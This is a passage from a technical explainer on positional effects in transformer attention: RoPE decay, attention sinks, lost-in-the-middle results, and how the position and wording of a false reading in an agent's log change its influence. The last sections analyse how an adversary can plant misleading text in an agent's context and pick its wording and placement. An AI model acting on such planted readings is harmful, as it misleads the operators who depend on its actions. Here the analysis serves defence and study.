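In *Round and Round We Go!*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) argue that decay is probably not the main reason RoPE is useful. Su and colleagues had illustrated decay with queries and keys whose entries are all 1. These are perfectly aligned at distance zero, so rotation can only worsen the match. When a query and key start misaligned, rotation can improve it. In the slowest-rotating pair, a starting angle of −0.3 radians gives the largest contribution at a distance of 3,000 tokens, so a head relying on that pair would favour the valve reading more after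 ten steps than when it arrived.

Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any distance, there is a key that gets the most attention at exactly that distance. They also prove that if queries and keys are independent random vectors, the expected logit is zero at every distance. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a head with independent queries and keys has no preference for any content either. Trained heads do prefer some content over others, and how distance affects their attention has to be tested by experiment.

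Barbero and colleagues measured how long the query and key arrows were at each speed in Gemma 7B, a language model from Google, since short arrows can contribute little to the logit. In every layer, the slowest pairs had the longest arrows on average, so most of the potential contribution came from pairs that barely respond to a few hundred tokens of distance. A few heads relied on the fastest pairs instead. One head in the first layer attended almost entirely to the previous token, whatever it was. Another attended to the previous token if it was an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token in the context.

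With RoPE, a head can put arbitrarily close to all of its attention on the previous token. A head without positional encoding cannot do this, because it gives identical vectors identical logits at every position. But attending sharply to particular content is harder over long distances. For a single rotating pair, Barbero and colleagues prove that a head cannot keep nearly all its attention on a chosen token in a sufficiently long context, because rotation eventually misaligns the query and key. They therefore trained models with 2 billion parameters in which the slowest quarter of the pairs did not rotate. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly on Wikipedia text, from 4.463 to 4.441, compared with 4.859 for a model with no positional encoding.

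Recent papers still disagree about whether attention decays with distance. *Beyond Real* (2025) states that attention between any query and key decreases on average with distance, and *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) also treats long-term decay as a property of RoPE. Chen, Lv and colleagues (2025), who propose an encoding without long-term decay, found that trained models learn decay only over short distances and that these models' attention over the whole context is U-shaped.

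Wu and colleagues prove a form of decay for RoPE, but only under narrow conditions. Only the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions may affect the attention score, queries and keys must start out almost aligned, and the context must be shorter than half a turn of that pair, or about 31,000 tokens at the standard speed. Even then, the decay is much weaker than with ALiBi. RoPE therefore doesn't make attention decay for every query and key, although trained RoPE models often favour nearby tokens.

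### Layers with no positional encoding

Some current hybrid models alternate global layers, which read the whole context, with local or recurrent layers, and use no positional encoding in the global ones. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) mentions one example, Kimi K3, an open model from 2026. The global layers can still favour recent tokens, because the causal mask and the other layers leave some information about position in the vectors.

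*LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such trace. Suppose that each position holds the average of independent random vectors for all tokens so far. Position 100 shares 81 tokens with position 81 but only 25 with position 25, so its vector is closer in direction to the one at position 81. But averaging more random vectors gives a shorter result, so the vector at position 81 is also shorter than the one at position 25, and the two effects cancel exactly in the dot product with position 100. LayerNorm removes the difference in length by giving all the vectors about the same length. The similarity with position 100 is then √(81/100) = 0.9 for position 81 and √(25/100) = 0.5 for position 25.

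Kim and colleagues proved that this ordering appears in the second layer's logits, in a network with random inputs and no learned weights. In their simulations with ten tokens, the effect was almost invisible because each position attended mostly to itself. It became clear when all the input vectors shared a common component, as the embeddings of trained models typically do, but adding residual connections weakened it. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) notes that many recent models have replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm. The result should carry over to RMSNorm, which rescales vectors to a fixed length, because the proof approximates LayerNorm in the same way. But Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that the result concerns the order of logits in one layer, not a token's total influence on the output.

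The effect also depends on the ratio of two positions rather than the distance between them, so it fades in long contexts. At token 30,000, the similarity in the averaging example is 0.995 for a token 300 back and 0.95 for one 3,000 back. Dawes and colleagues confirmed in untrained networks that global attention makes distant positions hard to tell apart in this way.

If each position in a local layer averages only the last 128 tokens, two positions 64 tokens apart share half of their inputs however long the context is. Their similarity is about 0.5, and it falls to zero when the positions are 128 tokens apart. In an untrained model, the next global layer doesn't use this pattern because its query and key matrices are random. Dawes and colleagues trained hybrid models with 350 million parameters and found that the logits in the global layers began to favour nearby tokens very early in training.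 Smaller windows gave lower prediction error. Performance collapsed when the windows were large and neither the global nor the local layers had positional encoding, which suggests that the models depended on positional information from the local layers.

### Measurements layer by layer

Rahimi and colleagues measured the combined result in four trained models. Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B use RoPE, while GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-2.7B add a learned vector for each position. Rahimi and colleagues moved a ten-word window along each text, so that every word appeared once at every position in the window. They then estimated how much of the prediction passed through each position at each layer.

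In the early layers, the last two words accounted for 30–40% of the total, compared with 20% if all positions counted equally. Their share rose with depth, and in the final layer the last word alone accounted for almost all of the total. The first two words accounted for more than 25% in the early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo but less in later layers, and in Phi-2 their share was low throughout.

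The rise toward the end is partly a result of the method. By the final layer, any information that still affects the output must have reached the last position, including information from earlier words that was passed along through intermediate positions. The profiles of the early layers better reflect the influence of the words themselves, and they show a much milder recency bias.

Profiles for stories with their words scrambled had correlations above 0.99 with profiles for the natural texts, so the average pattern does not depend on grammar or meaning. It could come from the architecture or from training, which can also produce biases that apply to any text. Content could still affect a particular prediction, since each profile averages over hundreds of words. Function words such as "the" and "of" had a stronger recency bias, while nouns, verbs and other content words had relatively more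 influence at the start of the window. The main patterns also appeared with 50-word windows, but even those are far shorter than ten steps of the pumping station's log.

### What is fixed and what is learned

Of these effects, only ALiBi's penalty favours recent tokens by a fixed amount in every text, whatever the model has learned, so it can be used in a worst-case bound. RoPE's rotation speeds are also fixed, but the learned queries and keys determine which distances RoPE favours. LayerNorm and local layers make nearby vectors more similar before any training, but this increases attention between them only if the query and key matrices give similar vectors higher scores, and training can weaken or reverse that tendency.

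*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) shows that the preference for recent tokens can be reduced without retraining, by weakening the positional part of the attention logits in the heads that use examples in the prompt. In both Llama and GPT-J, this made accuracy vary less with the order of the examples on all five datasets. The standard deviation fell from 0.30 to 0.18 for Llama on a sentiment dataset, but only from 0.41 to 0.40 for GPT-J on a hate-speech dataset.

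RoPE adds no penalty to the false valve reading that grows with each new token. If the question of whether valve 3 is closed comes up 3,000 tokens later, a head that matches on content can attend to the old reading as strongly as to a new one.

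## Attention sinks: why the first token gets so much attention

In most trained language models, the first token receives far more attention than any other, however far back it is. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a model with 15 billion parameters, 46.7% of attention went to the first token, averaged over layers, and 83% in one layer. That token is often a marker for the beginning of the text. Attention to it mostly switches heads off, so it affects the output less than its share of attention suggests.

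### The streaming experiment

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried to save memory by storing the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. When Llama-2-13B read a 65,000-token book with only the last 1,024 tokens stored, its perplexity was 5,158, which means it predicted the text very poorly. With the first four tokens and the last 1,020 stored, perplexity was 5.40. When four line breaks replaced the original first four tokens, it was 5.60, so the first tokens' position mattered much more than their content. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks.

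The damage varied widely between models. The table shows perplexity for different numbers of initial tokens in a fixed-size store (4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others).

| Model | None | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,360 | 11.9 | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| MPT-7B | 460 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.6 | 12.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.9 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 12.1 |

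Xiao and colleagues suspected that some models need several sinks because their training texts did not all start with the same token. They trained a small model with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text, and keeping that one token was enough to hold perplexity at 18.0. The model depended more on this token than an ordinary model does on its first tokens. Perplexity rose to 1,235 without the sink token, compared with 27.9 for an ordinary model that had lost its first tokens.

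Discarding the old text and recomputing all vectors from the recent tokens also works, probably because the first token of the shortened text becomes the new sink, but it is much slower.

### How a sink switches off a head

Suppose a head gives weight *a* to a sink with value vector *v<sub>s</sub>*, and let *v̄* be the weighted average of the other tokens' values. The head's output is

$$o=a\,v_s+(1-a)\,\bar v$$

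If *v<sub>s</sub>* is close to zero, only the second term matters, and *a* determines how much the other tokens contribute. At *a* = 0.9, they contribute at a tenth of full strength, and the residual connection carries the old vector forward almost unchanged. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in the Gemma 7B head that attends to a preceding apostrophe if there is one and to the first token otherwise. The first token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

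For this to work, the first token needs a high logit in every text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama and Qwen models achieve this. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same transformation to it whatever text follows. This turns its vector toward a direction that one or two early feed-forward networks amplify, producing values in the thousands, called massive activations, in a few of the vector's entries. In Llama 2 7B, they appear in the second of 32 layers, and the 31st layer cancels them.

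Normalisation then removes most of the differences between first tokens. If a vector has 4,096 numbers, two of them 1,000 and the rest 1 or −1, RMSNorm divides everything by about 22, so the two large entries become 45 and the others shrink to 0.045 or −0.045. Without the two large entries, the others would have stayed at 1 or −1. The sink's key is therefore almost the same in every text, and a head can learn queries that match it better than they match other keys. Sun and colleagues tried nearly the whole vocabulary in the first position of seven models, and at least 98% of the tokens developed massive activations there. Periods and line breaks sometimes develop them later in a text, because some early heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

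Massive activations work like constants built into the model. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which setting them to zero badly damaged a model, but setting them to their average over many texts had almost no effect.

Sinks form differently in other models. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position and a constant that each head adds to its queries. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) showed that the first feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into massive activations, which match that constant. Erasing the first token's own embedding left 99.7% of the sink's attention in place, but replacing the token's position vector with the one for position 2 left only 3%. Models without these components also have sinks, so a method that removes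 the sink from GPT-2 may not work in other models.

### Why models learn sinks

Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to softmax, which makes a head distribute all of its attention even when no token is relevant. The head therefore puts the surplus where it does little harm. Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a sink is unavoidable for one simple task. At a trigger token, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first, and at all other positions it must output zero. The value matrix cannot shrink ordinary tokens to zero because the model has to average them at the trigger. The first token has no content in this task, so its value can be zero, and nearly all attention has to go there whenever the model should output zero. The proof covers every single-layer softmax model with a small enough error.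 For deeper models, it guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at least one position. With ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, a model can solve the task without a sink.

The training objective also affects how much attention the first token gets. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models with about a million parameters to find a value hidden among filler. When the training loss covered only the final answer, 4.9% of attention went to the first token. When the models also had to predict every token of the partly random filler, 31.6% did, although individual runs ranged from 9% to 46%. This supports the idea that sinks form when heads must produce an output at many positions where there is little to find. However, these models barely learned the retrieval task, so the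 results are weak evidence about large ones.

Softmax may not be the only cause. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar concentration on the first token in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model without softmax attention. Ran-Milo cites other work that found no sinks in Mamba-based models. The results may differ because the studies defined attention differently for models that have no attention mechanism.

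Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect a model from over-mixing, in which repeated attention makes the vectors at different positions too similar. They changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The effect spread much further when they removed the marker at the start of the text. But Gemma may depend on that marker, so part of the spread could come from breaking the model.

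Their predictions about scale are better evidence. Deeper models and longer contexts cause more mixing, so they should lead to more sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on equal amounts of text and found that sinks were almost absent with a training context of 128 tokens and became common with longer ones. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads giving the first token at least 80% of their attention was 46% with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. But the larger models also have more heads, and might have more heads that are idle on any given text.

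A third explanation is based on the causal mask, which lets every later position attend to the first token. The collapse theorem of Wu and colleagues shows that attention through many layers tends to concentrate influence on that token. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) adds that a token which many later positions attend to also receives gradients from them during training. This explains well why the sink is usually at the start, but the mask alone can't explain the sink, because attention in an untrained model is nearly uniform. In GPT-2, changing the position vector removed the sink even though the mask stayed the same.

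*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found the first sinks in three models with about a billion active parameters after 0.3% to 2.1% of training. They appeared in the middle layers before the shallow ones, and eventually 52% to 81% of heads attended mainly to the first token. The layer where a sink forms also depends on the text. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) found that the sink in Qwen3 appeared at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40 others. Across several models, the overall structure of the hidden states began to change two to three layers before the sink appeared. Editing that structure slightly weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS.

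These accounts mostly answer different questions. Heads need a way to do nothing, deep models may need it more often to limit mixing between tokens, and the causal mask makes the first token the most convenient place to put unneeded attention. The best evidence that models need a way to do nothing, rather than the sink itself, comes from models given another way to do it.

### What removes sinks

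Qiu and colleagues multiplied each head's output by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the vector at the current position. A gate near zero directly shrinks the head's output to almost nothing, so it has the same effect as a factor 1 − *a* near zero. With gating, attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) confirms in a smaller model that gating keeps first-token attention much lower throughout training.

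Removing massive activations is not enough. Qiu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both trained models in which these shrank while sinks remained:

| Change | Sink before and after | Largest activations before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gate on the head's output (Qiu and colleagues) | 46.7% → 4.8% of attention | 1,053 → 94 |
| Gate on the values (Qiu and colleagues) | 46.7% → 29.7% of attention | 1,053 → 125 |
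| Extra normalisation after each block (Sun and colleagues) | 46.0% → 44.7% of heads | 3,818 → 520 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation (Sun and colleagues) | 46.0% → 61.0% of heads | 3,818 → 153 |

The causal link between massive activations and attention sinks also depends on the model. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama.

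Another remedy changes softmax itself. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* describes how OpenAI's gpt-oss models add a learned number *s* to each head, which acts as the logit of a token that isn't there:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{\ell_{ij}}}{e^{s}+\sum_{m\le i}e^{\ell_{im}}}$$

With the extra logit, the weights on real tokens can sum to much less than one. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test in which the logit absorbed most of the surplus attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The paper's final design leaves the logit out.

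Whether removing sinks helps models use very long contexts is less clear. Qiu and colleagues trained models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and tested them with RULER, a set of long-context tasks. At 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ordinary one 79.5. They then extended both models to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, which changes RoPE's rotation speeds. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. But the extension also lowered their scores at 32,000 tokens, to 72.9 for the gated model and 37.9 for the ordinary one. Much of the gated model's advantage therefore comes from losing less performance when extended. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt poorly to the new rotation speeds.

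According to Rizwan and colleagues, nobody has measured attention sinks in gated models at contexts longer than 128,000 tokens. Kimi K3 combines gates with a context of a million tokens, but its technical report gives benchmark scores and no sink measurements. In Rizwan and colleagues' own tiny models, gating had a smaller effect than the differences between training runs, probably because the gates had not yet learned to close.

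### Attention is not influence

Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on the sink, 5% on the false valve reading and 5% on everything else. If the sink's value vector is close to zero and the other value vectors are of similar length, the reading supplies about half of what the head adds to the stream, even though it would look unimportant on an attention map. The head adds little overall, so the reading's effect through it may still be small.

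The sink's key matters much more than its value. In this example, lowering the sink's logit by 1 raises the other tokens' combined weight from 10% to 23%, and raising it by 1 lowers their weight to 4%. A false reading cannot change the sink's key, because the mask stops the first token from attending to anything later. But it can change the queries at later positions, and so strengthen or weaken the head's output. A head that outputs almost nothing on thousands of ordinary logs might respond strongly to one unusual reading, so high average attention to the sink doesn't limit what an adversary can do through that head.

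### Changing the sink or evicting it

The line-break and vocabulary tests suggest that changing the first token's identity often has little effect, but this depends on training. Barbero and colleagues trained one small model with a fixed marker at the start of every context and another without it. The model trained without the marker used whatever token came first as its sink. When they removed the marker from the other model's input, its sink disappeared and its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which means the typical probability it gave the correct next token fell from about 1 in 15 to 1 in 1,900. The line-break result is an average over one long book, so some first tokens could still cause serious errors.

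Writing information into the sink affects the output. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade et al., 2026) let the first token attend to the whole prompt in one layer, so that later tokens could get a summary of the prompt from it. For Qwen3-VL-8B, average accuracy on four benchmarks with images rose from 77.3% to 78.6%, and attention shifted from the sink to the prompt. The sink is therefore nearly inert only while it holds nothing specific to the text. In an agent that lets the first token attend to later ones, a false reading could enter the vector that most heads attend to.

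Evicting the sink token is more dangerous than changing its content. If the sink disappears from the example above and the other logits stay the same, the weight on the valve reading jumps from 5% to 50%. Every other token's contribution also grows tenfold, and heads that should have added almost nothing to the residual stream start adding to it. An agent program can avoid this by keeping the start of the context when it clears old tool results, or by recomputing the shortened context. In models that use whichever token comes first as a sink, recomputing creates a new one. If a model was trained with a fixed marker, the recomputed context has to start with that marker.

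## Lost in the middle: how accuracy depends on where a fact sits

Language models often answer a question correctly when the relevant fact is at the beginning or end of the context, but fail when it is in the middle. Researchers call this effect "lost in the middle". It resembles the U-shaped influence profile that causal masks and residual connections produce, but accuracy also depends on the question, the surrounding text and the model's training. In recent models the effect has nearly disappeared from simple look-up tasks, but accuracy still varies widely with the fact's position in some harder tasks.

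### The original experiments

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Only one passage contained the answer. A search system had picked the others, which were relevant to the question but didn't answer it. They then moved the answer passage to different positions. The table shows accuracy with 20 passages (about 3,000 tokens in total) and with none.

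| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% |

Accuracy differed by 22 points between the best and worst positions for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but by only about 4 for Claude-1.3. With the answer in the tenth passage, GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly worse than with no passages, so the harm from the 19 unhelpful passages outweighed the benefit of the answer passage. Versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3 with longer context windows (the most tokens a model can read at once) had almost the same accuracy as the standard versions at every position.

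In a second task, the models were given a list of up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the identifier paired with a given key. The two Claude models were almost perfect. With 300 pairs, the accuracy of the long-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% when the matching pair was at the worst position. When Liu and colleagues put the key before the list as well as after it, the same model was right every time. The causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, so if the key comes only at the end, the model processes the whole list without any information about which pair matters. Repeating the question helped little on the Wikipedia task, where finding the answer takes more than an exact match.

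Liu and colleagues also found a U-shaped accuracy curve in MPT-30B before it was trained to follow instructions, so instruction training is not the main cause. Among Llama 2 models, the one with 7 billion parameters was more accurate only for facts near the end of the context, while those with 13 and 70 billion were more accurate for facts near either end.

### How full the context window is

Later studies produced conflicting evidence about whether the effect existed. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) suggest this is because the effect depends on the input's length relative to the model's window. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They placed the relevant text first, in the middle or last, and added irrelevant text until the input filled between 6% and 100% of the window.

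On average, the U was clearest when the input filled no more than about half the context window. In longer inputs, accuracy for facts at the start fell to the level of the middle or below. Models still used facts at the end well, and they did better the nearer a fact was to the end. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long contexts, reports similar results for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with text near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start.

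At 300 tokens per step, the pumping station's log would pass half of a 128,000-token window after about 213 steps. Early in the run, an agent built on one of these models might easily find a reading from the first step, but it might have trouble finding the same reading later. Veseli and colleagues suggest that the U-shaped pattern is stronger in short inputs because models train mostly on short texts, but they did not test this.

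Veseli and colleagues also paired each reasoning question with a simpler question about one of the facts it required. For example, if the text states that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, the retrieval question is whether Julie is younger than Julian, and the reasoning question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian. Llama-3.1-70B answered 76% of reasoning questions correctly when it got the paired retrieval question right, and 42% when it didn't. Position also affected reasoning accuracy much less when the retrieval answer was correct. They conclude that the position bias in reasoning comes largely from retrieval. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation, and each question had two possible answers, so some of the correct retrieval answers were lucky guesses.

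### Newer models

McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model with a window of about a million tokens. McKinnon inserted 20 invented snippets of dialogue at even intervals into scripts of the sitcom *Friends*, then asked 26 questions about them, such as which instrument Joey had signed up to learn. With its thinking mode off, the model answered all 26 correctly at every length tested, up to 92% of its window. Only one or two questions tested each position, and a model with a true accuracy of about 90% could also get all 26 right. Still, the results show no gap close to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22 points. The snippets were unrelated and did not conflict with one another.

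*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to the original, again with 20 passages and five positions, and with 500 questions per language. In English, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Gaps of two or three points may be partly chance, though most of the models showed a faint U-shaped pattern. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4's gap was 6.2 points. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 are the most recent models in this kind of test, though newer models exist.

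The test was also easier than the original, because Li and colleagues chose the 19 other passages at random. That alone probably doesn't explain the small gaps, since Liu and colleagues also tried random passages and still found that position mattered.

Position mattered even less when models reasoned at length before answering. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with its thinking mode than without it. Without thinking, the model failed to reconcile conflicting passages in 38% of these questions and overlooked the most relevant passage in 28%.

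Accuracy on reasoning tasks can still differ greatly between positions. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 long-context benchmarks and found none that controlled the position of a reasoning task, the surrounding text and the length together. Four recent model releases also left the standard long-context tests out of their main results tables. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment, placing a school maths problem either in the middle of a context or at its end. The rest of the context was ordinary prose, other maths problems with solutions, or other maths problems without them. The table shows accuracy for five of the nine models, first with the problem at the end, then in the middle.

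| Model | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens | Unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% → 8% | 98% → 22% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% → 68% | 100% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% → 96% | 100% → 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% → 98% | 100% → 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% → 96% | 98% → 78% |

MiMo-v2-Flash is the oldest of the five models. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost much less accuracy among solved problems, and the other three lost almost none. All five lost accuracy among unsolved problems. Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so small differences are weak evidence.

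Distance from the end cannot fully explain the loss of accuracy. When the surrounding text was ordinary prose, MiMo-v2-Flash did slightly better with the problem in the middle of 64,000 tokens than with the problem at the end. When the surrounding text contained other problems, the first five models tested often solved the wrong one. For problems in the middle, 76% of their wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% for problems at the end. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of accuracy when a problem is placed among other unsolved problems may come more from this confusion than from position itself.

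Their experiment moves the whole task within the context, whereas an agent's current task is usually clear from the start or end of its context. But a pumping station's log contains hundreds of readings in the same format, so it is more like a context full of similar maths problems than a sitcom script with 20 odd facts in it. The good results for Gemini 2.5 Flash may therefore not carry over to the log.

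### What training contributes

Architecture alone can't explain why accuracy drops for facts in the middle of the input in some causal transformers but hardly at all in others. In another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) argue that the effect is partly an adaptation to what models have to retrieve during training. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 nouns.

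When the task was to repeat the whole list in any order, all three models were almost perfect, but they tended to begin with the first items. When the task was to recall only the last one to seven items, recall was better for items nearer the end. Training on both tasks at once gave the GPT-2 models a U-shaped accuracy curve. The larger Llama model stayed almost perfect at every position, but it now began its recall from either end of the list.

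A task about the last few items naturally favours the end of a list, but repeating the whole list favours the beginning, even though every item matters equally. Salvatore and colleagues attribute this bias towards the beginning to processing text from left to right. A recurrent network, which also reads in that order, showed the same bias, while T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, did not. However, reading in both directions does not always prevent the bias. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) cites search models without a causal mask that strongly favour the beginning of documents. In its own experiment with eight search models, the position of the relevant text in the training data determined which part of a document the models favoured.

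Salvatore and colleagues also disabled the attention layers that had strong sinks. The advantage of the first items disappeared and recall fell across the whole list, but the models could still recall the last few items when that was the task. The researchers conclude that sinks help models retrieve information from the whole context. But disabling those layers also removes everything else they do. In the tiny models that Rizwan and colleagues studied, sink strength and position bias changed independently of each other.

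If training helps to create the bias, different training should reduce it. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes further training of Mistral-7B on artificial questions whose answers depended on segments of about 128 tokens, placed anywhere in contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The resulting model, FILM-7B, missed much less information in the middle of its context. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B at first had particular trouble with facts 30% to 80% of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and that more training on long texts greatly reduced the problem.

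These results make training a plausible explanation for why Gemini 2.5 Flash did so well. McKinnon also suggests improved positional encodings, such as ALiBi, but ALiBi penalizes attention to distant tokens, which makes them harder to use.

### Positional signals in the hidden states

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, tested whether the positional information that the causal mask leaves in the vectors makes facts in the middle harder to find. They gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. In layers 2 to 8, they changed the mask so that the tokens of the correct pair could attend only to that pair, as they would if it came first. In layers 15 to 20, where the model finds the answer and the mask was unchanged, attention to a pair in the middle rose almost to the level for a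 pair at the beginning. Accuracy rose too.

Changing the positional encoding of the correct pair was less effective. Giving it the position of the last pair helped somewhat, while giving it the position of the first pair made the model worse at finding pairs near the end.

The change to the mask also stops the content of earlier pairs from mixing into the vectors of the correct pair. This may make the correct pair easier to recognise, which could be another reason for the improvement. A narrower experiment gives better evidence for positional signals. Yu and colleagues found single entries in the vectors that rise or fall steadily with position. When they subtracted a fixed amount from one of these entries at a given pair, attention to that pair increased greatly.

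They then built a correction that rescales one such entry only when the last token computes its attention. It improved results on lost-in-the-middle tests by up to 15.2% and worked with both RoPE and ALiBi models. Developers can therefore adjust position bias after training, at least partly.

### Why a passage that is hard to find can still do harm

These tests measure whether a model uses a helpful fact to answer a question. To judge safety, we also need to know whether a model resists a false passage, and low accuracy in the middle of the context doesn't show that it does.

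The same passage can be hard to find for one question and easy for another. In the key-value task of Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo missed some pairs more than half the time, but it found every one when the prompt stated the key first. An agent effectively asks a new question at every step. It may overlook the false reading "valve 3 closed" while it summarises pressure trends, then find it immediately when it has to choose a valve. Finding the reading once can be enough to make it easy to find again, because any copy the agent makes in its notes is at the end of the context, where models find facts most easily.

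Measurements of misleading passages support this. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B five passages and moved a highly misleading one between positions. The model should have replied that the passages contained no answer. The probability that it gave one anyway was 36–44% with the misleading passage at the beginning or end, and still 28–34% with it in between.

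They also added the misleading passage to contexts that contained the answer. It lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average in the middle position, where it was least distracting, and by about 7 points in the last position, where it was most distracting. Moving it from the worst position to the best therefore removed only a small part of the harm. The contexts had only five passages, though, and the gap could be wider in longer ones.

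Measuring accuracy can also miss a passage's influence on the model. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) tested models on nine positive film reviews and one negative one. The negative review shifted the model's output probabilities most when it came first or last. The final answers alone would not have shown this pattern. Similarly, a passage in the middle may make a wrong action more likely without making it the most likely one.

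Nor do false passages always do most harm where helpful facts are easiest to find. Several studies have compared positions directly, with conflicting results:

- In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), Qwen-2.5-7B solved 94% of maths problems when a wrong answer stood in a header before the question, but only 41% when it was the final step of the reasoning the model had been given.
- In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), the order was reversed. Qwen3-8B, acting as a judge, accepted 61% of answers when false statements came at the start of the reasoning and 86% when they came at the end.
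- *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports that earlier evidence contributed more than later evidence in all seven models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

The wording of the false passage explains some of the disagreement. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a note giving a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question without an argument caused errors in 21.7% of cases when it came after the options and 10.9% when it was in the system message at the start. When the note argued for the wrong answer, it caused more errors near the start.

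The effect of position also depends on the surrounding text. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested statements that contradicted what small models had learned in training. Pythia-2.8B followed the statement in 92.5% of cases when ordinary prose separated it from the question, but in only 40.7% when it came immediately before the question. When the prose mentioned other capital cities, the statement usually had the least effect in the middle. An adversary who can choose the wording of a false reading therefore has some control over which positions are dangerous.

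Failing to use a fact can also prolong an earlier error. Suppose the agent has wrongly noted that valve 3 is closed, and a second sensor then reports that it is open. If that report ends up in the middle of a long log and the agent overlooks it, the agent will keep acting as if the valve were closed.

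## How fast an old passage fades as the context grows

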